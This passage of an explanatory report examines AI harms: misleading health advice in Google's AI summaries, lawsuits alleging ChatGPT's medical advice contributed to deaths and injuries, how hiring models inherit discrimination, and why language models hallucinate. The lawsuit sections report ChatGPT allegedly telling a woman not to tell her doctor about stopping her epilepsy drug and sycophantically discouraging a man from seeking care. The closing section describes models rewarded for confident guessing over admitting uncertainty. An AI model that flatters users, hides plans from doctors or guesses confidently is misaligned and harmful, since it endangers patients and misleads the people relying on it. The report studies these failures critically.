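One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*, Anna Jewell, a director at the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK, called this "completely incorrect" and said following it could be really dangerous. Pancreatic cancer often makes it hard to digest food and keep weight on, and patients who lose too much weight may become too weak for chemotherapy or surgery. Avoiding high-fat foods removes calories they need. Doctors recommend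 less fat for some other digestive conditions, so the summary may have included sound advice meant for a different disease.

A search for the normal range for liver blood tests returned what the Guardian described as "masses of numbers, little context", with no allowance for a patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. Each number may well have been right for some patients at some laboratories, but a person with liver disease could compare a result with the wrong range, decide that it is normal and skip a follow-up appointment.

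Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots. The objection is reasonable in principle, since cropping an image can remove a caveat, but it doesn't justify the advice about fat unless the missing part contradicted it. Google later removed the summaries for the liver-test searches and said that it makes broad improvements when summaries lack context. In February the Guardian reported that the notice advising people to consult a professional appeared only after a reader expanded the summary, and then below the additional text. This weakens Google's objection, because a reader who stops after the first few lines sees little more than an incomplete screenshot would show.

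The Guardian did not identify a patient whom the summaries had injured, though some people may have followed the advice. Someone who eats less fat after reading two lines above a list of search results may not remember where the idea came from. The investigation is strong evidence that Google showed the public false health information, but it doesn't establish how many people acted on it or came to harm.

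### Lawsuits over ChatGPT's advice

At least four lawsuits in 2026 accused OpenAI of causing a death or a serious illness through medical advice from ChatGPT.

| Person and date of lawsuit | Alleged advice | Injury |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Nelson, May | Combining the anti-anxiety drug Xanax with kratom, a herbal supplement, was safe | Fatal accidental overdose in 2025 |
| Scott Winters, July | Tenderness in his groin was probably not dangerous | Blood clots in both lungs in July 2025 |
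| David Rosenthal, October | Which medications to take, and in what doses | Hospital stay for mental health problems in 2025 |
| Bowen Wan, October | A schedule for coming off her epilepsy drug | Death in February 2026 |

No court has ruled on whether these claims are true. But the people suing can quote saved conversations, which the doctors in the bromide case could not do. This evidence is limited because their lawyers choose which messages to quote.

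#### Bowen Wan

Wan, who lived in Seattle, had taken the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine for several years. After learning that her employer was eliminating her job, she feared that problems with her memory and speech would make it hard to find another, and she asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the dose. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports her family's allegation that ChatGPT drew up a schedule to take her off the drug over about 25 days and later sped it up. According to the complaint, her daily dose fell from 400 milligrams to zero (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). When she had seizures and other symptoms, ChatGPT allegedly described them as part of recovery and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan.

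The evidence of what ChatGPT wrote is stronger here than in the other lawsuits, because the New York Times also reported on the chat logs. In them, Wan asked about her concerns with reducing the drug at least 158 times. ChatGPT occasionally urged her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually did not. She averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). A tester who asked her question once might have received one of the good answers and concluded that ChatGPT was safe.

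A schedule for reducing a drug can be unsafe, but it is a plan, so it can't be false the way a statement of fact can. The clearest false claim the family reports is that her symptoms were part of recovery. A seizure in someone coming off an anti-seizure drug is a warning that she may still need it.

The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a diagnosis used when a person with epilepsy dies without another explanation. Frequent seizures raise the risk, but such deaths also occur among people who take their medication as prescribed. The finding is therefore consistent with the family's claim that reducing her medication contributed to her death, but doesn't prove it.

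#### Scott Winters

Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, had been ill since 2022 and felt that several doctors had dismissed his symptoms. He started using ChatGPT in June 2024. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), written by his lawyers, describes a gradual change in its answers. When he asked in October 2024 why his thigh went numb, the answer included advice to consult a healthcare provider. By 2025, ChatGPT was offering him treatment plans with fewer such reminders. It also diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure.

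In the summer of 2025 he reported dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. ChatGPT allegedly suggested that he stay in his recliner, move little, and treat his condition as serious only after at least eight to ten more episodes. A couple of weeks later, on 13 July, he called an ambulance with a racing heart and shortness of breath. He had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. Shortly before the ambulance call, he had asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it called this "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his digestive and pelvic problems.

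If the quotations are accurate, this is under-triage, meaning advice to seek less urgent care than the patient needs. Clots often form in the veins of the legs or pelvis when someone sits still for a long time, and then travel to the lungs. The advice could therefore have harmed Winters by keeping him immobile or by delaying his treatment. The complaint alleges both, and says that his doctors thought immobility had probably brought on the embolism.

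However, Winters has said that he had serious symptoms of an embolism for six weeks while ChatGPT attributed them to something else (Social Media Victims Law Center's *Pastor Sues After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*). If so, the clots began forming well before the message about eight to ten more episodes. That message might have delayed his treatment or made the clots worse, but it could not have caused the first ones. It also refers to his "current" rest in the recliner, so he was already resting when he received it. A court would need the earlier conversations to tell whether ChatGPT had suggested resting or he had decided to on his own.

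Winters's lawyers blame sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Winters used GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026. An April 2025 update made the model overly agreeable and flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it, according to a Reuters report published by ARY News, *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026). The update is unlikely to explain messages from late June and July, though the model may still have been too agreeable without it.

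#### Sam Nelson and David Rosenthal

Nelson was 19 and had asked ChatGPT about mixing drugs and managing their side effects. His parents allege that ChatGPT suggested it was safe to combine Xanax with kratom, despite the known risks, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuit as Texas Couple Alleges ChatGPT Role*. In a Tech Justice Law press release, a lawyer who helped bring the case says that ChatGPT recommended the combination without warning that it could be fatal. The exact messages would show whether ChatGPT made a false statement or left out a warning. It is also unclear whether Nelson would have taken the drugs anyway. If he had already decided to, a clear warning might still have saved him, but the advice would not be why he took them.

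Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, says ChatGPT reassured him when he chose to ignore his doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports that he was hospitalized soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. The timing alone is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused the hospitalization, because people often start asking about medication when their mental health is already getting worse.

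#### What the lawsuits could establish

All four lawsuits allege that ChatGPT gave medical advice without a licence. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes this as a central allegation in Wan's case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* explains that the Nelson complaint also relies on a California law that prohibits AI from giving the impression that its medical advice comes from a licensed person. A plaintiff could win on this point without proving that ChatGPT wrote anything false, just as a person who prescribes the right dose without a licence is still practising medicine unlawfully. The Nelson family's negligence and wrongful death claims are a better test because they require proof that OpenAI's conduct contributed to the death.

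OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said of the Winters case that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never be a substitute for medical care. He said that treating chatbots "as the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies a bigger problem. Winters's years of frustration with doctors support this point. But advice can contribute to an injury without being its only cause, and Wan's family claims only that the advice contributed.

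Winters wants the court to make ChatGPT end a conversation when someone needs immediate medical help. That would help only if the model recognised the emergency. According to the complaint, ChatGPT treated the tenderness in his groin as a minor symptom, so the rule might never have applied. He also asks the court to pause the release of ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload their medical records, until outsiders have audited its safety.

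### Why the number of cases is misleading

The public cases are almost certainly a small fraction of the injuries. A doctor can connect an illness to a chatbot only if the patient mentions using one, and the man with bromide poisoning did so only after his psychosis had begun to subside. Someone who stays at home because a chatbot called their chest pain harmless may be recorded only as a patient who came in late. If the patient dies, relatives may not be able to open the account or even know that it exists. American drug manufacturers must report serious side effects to the government, but doctors and AI companies have no similar general duty to report injuries from a chatbot's advice.

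Near misses are even less visible. One became public because a hospital doctor in training described it in Biomedical Odyssey, a Johns Hopkins medical blog. A chatbot had made a dramatic recommendation to a patient based on a mildly abnormal test result, and the patient brought it to the doctor before acting on it.

The cases that become public are also unusual. Medical journals publish case reports on rare or instructive conditions, and bromide poisoning had become rare. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) argues that the patient's hallucinations were more interesting to psychiatrists than AI's role. Lawyers look for severe injuries, preserved conversations and a defendant with money. On the web page announcing Winters's lawsuit, the law firm also offers to review readers' own chatbot injuries for free. All four lawsuits are against OpenAI, but this is poor evidence that ChatGPT gives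 worse advice than its competitors, because it also has very many users.

Retellings of the bromide case change some details. In The Mining Journal's *urology pearls when ai advice turns toxic* (2025), a urologist calls the patient "Jerry" and acknowledges some minor changes to the story. According to Psychiatric Times, the doctors recognised the poisoning only once they knew what he had been taking, but in the case report they suspected bromide from the blood tests before he told them about his experiment.

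Chatbot advice that helps someone rarely leads to a case report. If a chatbot tells someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance and the person survives, the hospital records a heart attack that it treated in time. The patient in the Johns Hopkins blog received a misleading recommendation, but the doctor thought the chatbot had also made the patient more engaged in their care. The urologist who retold the bromide case uses ChatGPT extensively for difficult medical problems in his office.

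To turn these cases into a rate, researchers would need to know how many people ask AI for medical advice and how many are harmed by it. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day. If the answers led to serious injury for one in a million of those users each day, there would be about 14,600 injuries a year. At one in a billion, there would be about 15. A handful of lawsuits and one well-documented poisoning are compatible with either figure.

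## How a hiring model learns to discriminate

An employer that trains a hiring model wants to find the applicants who would do the job well. Most past applicants never worked there, so the employer has no record of how they would have performed. It does have records of whom managers hired, and perhaps whom they later promoted, so developers often train the model to predict those decisions instead. A new applicant's score is an estimate of how often managers hired similar people in the past. If the managers discriminated, a model that accurately predicts their decisions will discriminate too. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues write in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that bias in past hiring is then "baked into the algorithm itself".

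A hiring model can discriminate without anyone intending it to. Barocas and Selbst (2014) argue in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that such discrimination almost always emerges from the algorithm's use rather than from a programmer's conscious choice, and that this makes its source unusually hard to find.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 equally able people applied to a firm, 800 men and 200 women. Managers hired 20 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women. Half the women and none of the men listed a women's club on their résumés, but listing one did not affect a woman's chance of being hired. The firm now deletes each applicant's sex and trains a model on the rest of the file. The club is the only remaining feature that correlates with who was hired.

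| Résumé | Men | Women | Hired | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists a women's club | 0 | 100 | 10 | 10/100 = 10% |
| Lists no women's club | 800 | 100 | 160 + 10 = 170 | 170/900 = 18.9% |

If the firm interviews everyone who scores above 15 per cent, all the men pass and half the women do, so the impact ratio is 0.5.

The managers' own decisions had the same ratio, but they gave every woman a one in ten chance of a job. With the model, women who list no club do as well as men, and women who list one have no chance. The cut-off can also make the overall disparity worse. If every woman had listed a club, the scores would have been 20 per cent for men and 10 per cent for women, and the same cut-off would have rejected all 200 women, whereas the managers hired some.

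### Why deleting the revealing word fails

Deleting the club, as Amazon's engineers did with the word "women's", would fix the bias if nothing else on the résumés differed between men and women. Everyone would then score 18 per cent.

But suppose 60 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men have a gap in employment, which the managers ignored. The managers hired 12 of the 120 women and 16 of the 80 men with a gap, or 14 per cent overall. They hired 152 of the 800 people without a gap, or 19 per cent. Only people without a gap now pass the cut-off of 15 per cent, which means 90 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. The impact ratio is 0.44, slightly worse than before the repair, and the managers' bias against women has also lost the 80 men with a gap their interviews.

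The firm could delete the gap as well, but the college, the choice of verbs and the hobbies would remain. Each may reveal little about an applicant's sex, but a model can combine them. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training a second model to guess the protected trait from all the other features. For a randomly chosen man and woman from a widely used income dataset, the model's scores correctly identified which was which about 93 per cent of the time.

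Deleting a trait from the training data helps less when the remaining variables are strongly correlated with it. Wang, Saillet and colleagues (2025), in *Study of the influence of a biased database*, simulated 5,000 hiring rounds with five candidates each and trained five standard algorithms on the results. When the simulated recruiters were fair, the algorithms picked the best candidate up to about 97 per cent of the time. In the worst biased cases, this fell to about 55 per cent. Removing the traits that had attracted discrimination helped considerably when their correlation with the other variables was weak (0.2), but hardly at all when it was very strong (0.8). In one scenario, a simple model gave the correlated variables little weight while the trait was included and more once it was removed.

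Wang and colleagues regard a correlation of 0.8 as almost unheard of in management research, so anonymising applications has some use. But that figure applies to single variables, and a résumé contains dozens of them.

Some proxies also carry real information about the job. In their *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) to the EEOC, Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors, but stopped using it because residential segregation ties distance to race. Other companies kept it, and an employer that does so may be able to defend it as job-related. Using the women's club as a feature has no good defence of this kind, since the applicants were equally able. The firm might well think it does, because its files show that managers hired fewer people who listed one.

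### Biased labels and other sources of bias

The outcome that a model learns to predict is called its label, and in the worked example the labels were biased. The model would have discriminated even with equal numbers of women and men in the data, although a shortage of women is a popular explanation for such bias, especially in Amazon's case. If the firm had received 500 applications from each sex and hired at the same two rates, club members would still score 10 per cent and everyone else 16.7 per cent, and the impact ratio would still be 0.5.

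A shortage of examples from one group harms that group when different features predict success in different groups. Barocas and Selbst imagine a firm where many younger employees and a few older ones excel, but the two groups have different credentials. The model learns mostly from the younger employees, so it undervalues the older ones' credentials. Coarse information can have a similar effect. If the files show which school an applicant attended but not their grades, the model can't identify an excellent student who went to a poor school.

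To compare the two problems, Ceccon and colleagues removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and then tested the model on unaltered data. In the income dataset, the original model was 8 percentage points better at recognising high-earning men than high-earning women. Removing 80 per cent of the women raised this gap to only 9 points, and removing all of them raised it to 21. Mislabelling one in five of the high-earning women also raised it to 21 points, and mislabelling all of them raised it to 55. In an employment dataset whose other features revealed little about ethnicity, even mislabelling every employed member of the minority raised the gap only from 5 points to 9. Biased labels therefore seem to do the most damage when the data also contains strong proxies for group membership.

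None of the datasets came from hiring. The result also doesn't rule out Barocas and Selbst's case, because the same features may have predicted the outcome in both groups. But it suggests that an employer shouldn't expect to fix a biased model by adding more women's files if the same managers made the decisions recorded in them.

An employer can train a model to predict job performance instead of managers' hiring decisions, but then it has to define good performance. Supervisors' ratings can be as biased as hiring decisions, and even a measure that is accurate can be a bad choice. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues give the example of a data-entry firm that measures output by hours at work because it considers an unused computer a waste. Women who work shorter hours because of duties at home would score badly even if they entered more data than anyone else.

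The model's own selections can then become training data. Suppose the firm in the worked example has 180 jobs and fills them at random from the 900 people who passed the cut-off. It hires none of the 100 club members and 20 per cent of everyone else. A model trained on the records of this round will score club members at zero, even though no manager has become more prejudiced.

Performance data have a related flaw, because a firm observes performance only for the people it hires. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by competent women and hires only women who interview badly. The data don't record how these women interviewed, so a model trained on their performance will underrate women with the same qualifications who would have interviewed well. A firm could test for both problems by interviewing a few low-scoring applicants chosen at random, though this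 would take some of recruiters' time.

### When fairness criteria conflict

An employer that wants to check its model has to decide what a fair result would look like, and several reasonable definitions are incompatible. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions, which in hiring would be:

- A score means the same in each group. Of the people who score 70 per cent, about 70 per cent of the men and 70 per cent of the women turn out to be suitable.
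- Suitable people have the same average score in each group.
- Unsuitable people have the same average score in each group.

They proved that no scoring method can satisfy all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, meaning the same share of suitable people. A method can come close to all three only when one of these exceptions nearly holds.

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Let p be the share of a group that is suitable, PPV the share of those advanced who are suitable, FNR the share of suitable people rejected, and FPR the share of unsuitable people advanced. Then

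FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but a different p, their FPRs have to differ. Here is an invented tool that advances applicants from two groups of 100:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants (p) | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Applicants advanced | 50 | 20 |
| Suitable people among those advanced (PPV) | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
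| Suitable people rejected (FNR) | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 20 = 20% |
| Unsuitable people advanced (FPR) | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |

The tool would have to advance 16 unsuitable people from group B instead of 4 to give them the same 20 per cent chance. Then only half the people it advanced from group B would be suitable, and recruiters would soon trust its recommendations for that group less. The impact ratio in the table is 0.4, so a tool can do well on two of these measures and still fall far below the four-fifths threshold.

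A dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, prompted both papers. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, the score labelled 45 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk, against 23 per cent of white ones. Some imbalance in the errors was unavoidable because a given score meant roughly the same risk for both groups, while their recorded reoffending rates differed (51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones).

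These results don't excuse the firm in the worked example, because its applicants were equally able and so the criteria don't conflict. The base rates differ only in the firm's files, where managers hired 20 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women. A model that used sex directly would give those rates as its scores. If the firm then checked the scores against the same files, they would pass a test of whether they meant the same in each group. An employer that blames a disparity on different base rates therefore needs evidence of ability that doesn't come from its managers' past choices.

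The conflict is also less harmful in hiring than in court. A defendant wrongly labelled high-risk may go to jail, whereas a tool that wrongly advances an unsuitable applicant gives them an interview. Rejecting suitable people hurts applicants most, and the table shows that a tool can in principle make that error equally rare in both groups. In practice, a single cut-off will usually reject a larger share of the suitable people in the group with the lower base rate. Separate cut-offs could correct this, but the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests.

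Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan don't recommend which condition to give up. They point out that their theorem applies equally to human decision-makers, so an employer can't avoid the choice by returning hiring decisions to managers.

### Language models have no hiring record to copy

A language model learns from general text that contains many associations between groups and kinds of work, such as men with careers and women with family. It can apply these associations to a candidate even if nobody ever gave it a biased hiring decision. It has an employer's own decisions to copy only if the employer includes past hires in the prompt as examples.

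In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026), six small language models rated how well a job suited a candidate on a scale of 1 to 10. The candidates' profiles were identical except for a stated sex or race. Women scored lower when the job advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and words such as "supportive" partly reversed the penalty. Advertisements that asked for things like "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-white candidates. An employer could therefore introduce bias just by rewording an advertisement. The effect on women is harder to attribute to wording alone, because the main test also changed the job titles, for example from regional director to patient care coordinator. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones.

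After a model learns from general text, developers usually train it further to avoid answers that look prejudiced. This later training could cancel an association the model learned from the text, or over-correct it. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an audit in which leading models marked down Black men but favoured Black women, and they call the second result over-correction. That explanation is plausible, but to test it, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after its later training, because the scores alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

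This makes the direction of a language model's bias hard to predict. A model trained on a firm's files will probably disadvantage the same groups the firm's managers did, but a language model may disadvantage those groups or favour them. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes the risks of generative models as harder to anticipate than those of earlier hiring tools.

### Whether a model is easier to inspect than a manager

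Managers discriminate too, and it is often very hard to prove. A manager who rejects a woman may lie about the reason or not know it, and nobody can rerun the decision with a man in her place. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that a model can make discrimination easier to detect, provided the law requires firms to keep the right records. In the worked example, an investigator could add a women's club to a man's résumé and see his score fall from 18.9 to 10 per cent.

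The investigator could also check what the developers told the model to predict, which features they supplied and which past applicants they included. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that standard training is mechanical once the developers have made those choices, so any discrimination must have entered through them. A firm could calculate how much its predicted sales would fall for each reduction in a disparity, which would make a claim of business necessity much easier to test.

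A model may also be easier to correct, sometimes by giving it the information that anonymising removes. Suppose managers rate salesmen sensibly but give every saleswoman the lowest rating. Without data on sex, a model has to treat a low rating as the same bad sign for everybody. With that data, it can learn from the sales figures that the ratings don't predict how well women sell, and disregard them for women. This works because the sales figures are accurate. In the worked example, adding applicants' sex would backfire because the hiring decisions are biased. The model would score every woman at 10 per cent and reject them all.

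The law also makes this bias harder to correct. Cofone's *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* describes a paradox in which an employer has to ignore protected traits to avoid disparate treatment but consider them to avoid disparate impact.

The argument for inspection depends on access, which outsiders seldom have. Workday, for example, has withheld its own bias tests from the people suing it. *Invisible Filters* (2025) cites a 2020 review of commercial hiring tools that found vendors often failed to support their claims of reduced bias or provide meaningful technical documentation. An employer using a language model can rerun a decision with a different name as often as it likes, but it usually can't examine the training data, and no developer chose a hiring outcome for the model to predict. Most of what Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues would have an investigator check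 therefore either doesn't exist or is inaccessible.

An algorithm can be easier to inspect than a recruiter without being fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared methods on a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched the CV database by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than those from AI matching alone. This evidence comes from one platform, and recruiters elsewhere may do worse.

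Even complete access wouldn't reveal every biased label. In the worked example, an investigator who read all the firm's files would find that managers hired 10 per cent of the club members, but would find no evidence that these women were as able as the men. Barocas and Selbst warn that there is frequently "no obvious method" for removing the effects of past discrimination from historical data. The firm would need separate evidence of ability, such as work samples that assessors mark without knowing who produced them.

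## Why language models state medical falsehoods with confidence

A language model can state falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from was true, whereas hiring models mostly learn their bias from biased records. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute these falsehoods to both pretraining and later training in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a body of text, which leads to errors about facts that the text seldom or never mentions. Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", so developers end up rewarding guesses. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. In April 2026, Nature published a revised version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

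### How imitation produces errors

The first step is that writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. A model that wrote only valid statements, and wrote them as often as they occur in real text, could also sort valid statements from invalid ones, because it would give the valid ones a higher probability.

To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test that mixes equal numbers of valid statements and random plausible errors. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as rejecting it otherwise. They prove that

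error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the cut-off and how often such statements occur in real text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. The proof doesn't depend on the model's design or on writing one word at a time. It does assume error-free training text, so real models should do worse.

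Suppose 30 per cent of real text consists of true statements that the model has barely learned, so it gives each one a probability no higher than the cut-off, 1/|E|. If δ is near zero, the model will also produce statements from below the cut-off about 30 per cent of the time. Few of the statements in that range are true, and none has a probability above 1/|E|, so true statements can make up only a small part of that 30 per cent, and the rest must be false.

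The bound is strongest for birthdays. If a model has never seen someone's birthday, it can only spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies them all as invalid and gets the valid half of the test wrong. The valid replies are the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364. If real text always gives a date, δ is zero and the bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7 per cent.

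Suppose the model replies "I don't know" every time. It makes no errors, and the theorem allows this. The model always gives a reply that never appears in real text, so δ rises to 1 and the bound falls below zero, where it rules nothing out. The bound therefore constrains only models that give answers about as often as answers appear in real text, and it doesn't prove that hallucination is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else.

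A language model that may decline to answer can avoid hallucinating by saying less, yet many people have concluded that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and Vempala's proof in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* may have encouraged them, since it left out the option of declining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also maintains that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, which is plausible for a model that has to answer every question.

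Adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough to stop a model from inventing facts. If people writing that text decline to give a date 40 per cent of the time, a model that imitates them faithfully will decline about 40 per cent of the time and invent a date the rest of the time. It has learned how often people decline, but it hasn't yet learned to decline when it lacks the fact.

### Facts that appear once

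Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern predicts, a model will be missing. They use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then about 20 per cent of those that come up later will be new to the model, and a pretrained model should get at least that share wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about country capitals, which appear often in the training text.

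The full theorem subtracts several corrections. One is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. It is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 points for 100 million.

Some medical facts appear in far more texts than others. Thousands of texts mention that aspirin can cause bleeding, while the right dose of a drug for a child with a rare metabolic disease may appear in a single case report. Drug interactions are thinly covered because there are so many possible combinations, with 499,500 pairs among a thousand drugs.

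The theorem applies only partly to these facts. Drug interactions often follow a pattern, for example when the same liver enzyme breaks down both drugs, so a good model can infer some that it has never read about. A dose may also have only four plausible wrong values instead of 364. One of the corrections subtracted from the bound is 2/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible wrong values, so with four it would be a half, leaving a weak bound. The theory gives good reason to expect errors to cluster in rare diseases, unusual doses and uncommon combinations, but it doesn't give a rate for them.

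The theory explains invented references less well. Several web pages usually mention a published trial, so few references should appear only once, yet models have often invented references. In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They may be right, but then a model can also hallucinate about facts that appear many times in its training data.

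This kind of proof also defines "valid" narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a fact is anything the source documents could contain, true or not. By that standard, a model that repeats a withdrawn guideline from old textbooks would not be hallucinating.

### How grading rewards a guess

Later training has reduced many kinds of error, including common misconceptions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right about a dose, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were 1 per cent.

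They propose to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2). The same guess, with a 30% chance of being right, now earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so the model scores higher by abstaining. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when the model's chance of being right is above t.

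| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 30% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

One review of ten influential tests found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks each answer out of ten, and its instructions could place an honest "I don't know" below an answer that contains factual errors. Models used as graders also tend to favour longer answers and sometimes mark fluent falsehoods as correct.

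OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly every question and got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52 per cent of the questions, got 22 per cent right and got 26 per cent wrong. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

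Test scores affect models because developers use them to choose which version to release. Some developers also train on test questions directly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In this training, any reply without the right number earns zero, so the model is never rewarded for declining to answer.

The size of this effect is uncertain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate their effects empirically. The distinction matters in practice because a penalty for wrong answers can make a model decline a question about a rare disease but can't teach it the answer.

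### Why a wrong answer sounds certain

Grammar and medical phrasing follow patterns that recur in millions of sentences, so a model learns them almost perfectly even when it has learned nothing about a particular fact. An invented dose therefore reads like a correct one, whereas an unsure doctor may visibly hesitate or look the dose up.

A language model's probabilities often reflect uncertainty that its wording leaves out. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched how often it was right after pretraining, but the match was worse after later training. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar change in four families of small open models. Overconfidence rose by an average of 9 percentage points during training on preferred answers, while accuracy hardly changed.

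Grading also favours precise answers. In a test of birthdays, "30 September" might earn a point, but "some time in autumn" can't. A model that has learned to give exact answers will tend to write "250 milligrams twice a day" where "a low dose, but ask a pharmacist" would be more honest.

### Other routes to a false answer

A model may also give a false answer when it has the right information or could easily get it.

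Training can produce sycophancy, which Winters's lawyers blame for the advice he received. Developers commonly ask people to compare two answers, then train the model to produce the kind that people preferred. Few raters can check every medical claim, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. If raters favor agreement slightly more often than they should, training will make it more common. A model might correctly answer that antibiotics don't cure colds, then give reasons to agree with a user who insists that they always work for him. Better medical knowledge wouldn't prevent this, because the model's first answer was already correct.

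A false premise can mislead a model even if the user expresses no opinion. A user who asks "How many days of antibiotics will clear my flu?" assumes that antibiotics work against flu, which they don't. In ordinary text, people usually answer a question without disputing its premise, so the most probable continuation is a number of days. Tests may reinforce this tendency to accept premises, because nearly all their questions have an answer.

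Retrieval, in which the model searches for documents and writes its answer from them, can fail in several ways. The page may be wrong, out of date or about a different disease, as perhaps happened with Google's advice on pancreatic cancer. The model can also misread a good page. If a leaflet gives a child's daily dose as 40 milligrams per kilogram, split in two, and the model takes that figure as the size of each half, the child would get twice the right amount. The answer may link to the leaflet, which makes it look better supported than a guess from memory. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

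Finally, the model may lack a fact about the patient and not ask for it. Whether ibuprofen is a safe suggestion depends on the person's kidneys, other medicines and any pregnancy, and a typical question mentions none of these. Peng and colleagues put the ability to keep collecting information and adjust to it at the top of their five levels of medical reasoning. Tests do little to encourage this ability, since a request for clarification usually scores zero, as does "I don't know". The mathematical theory doesn't cover such errors either, because it evaluates an answer only against the question as written. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) object more broadly that treating hallucination as factual error misses persuasive content that distorts but passes an accuracy check.

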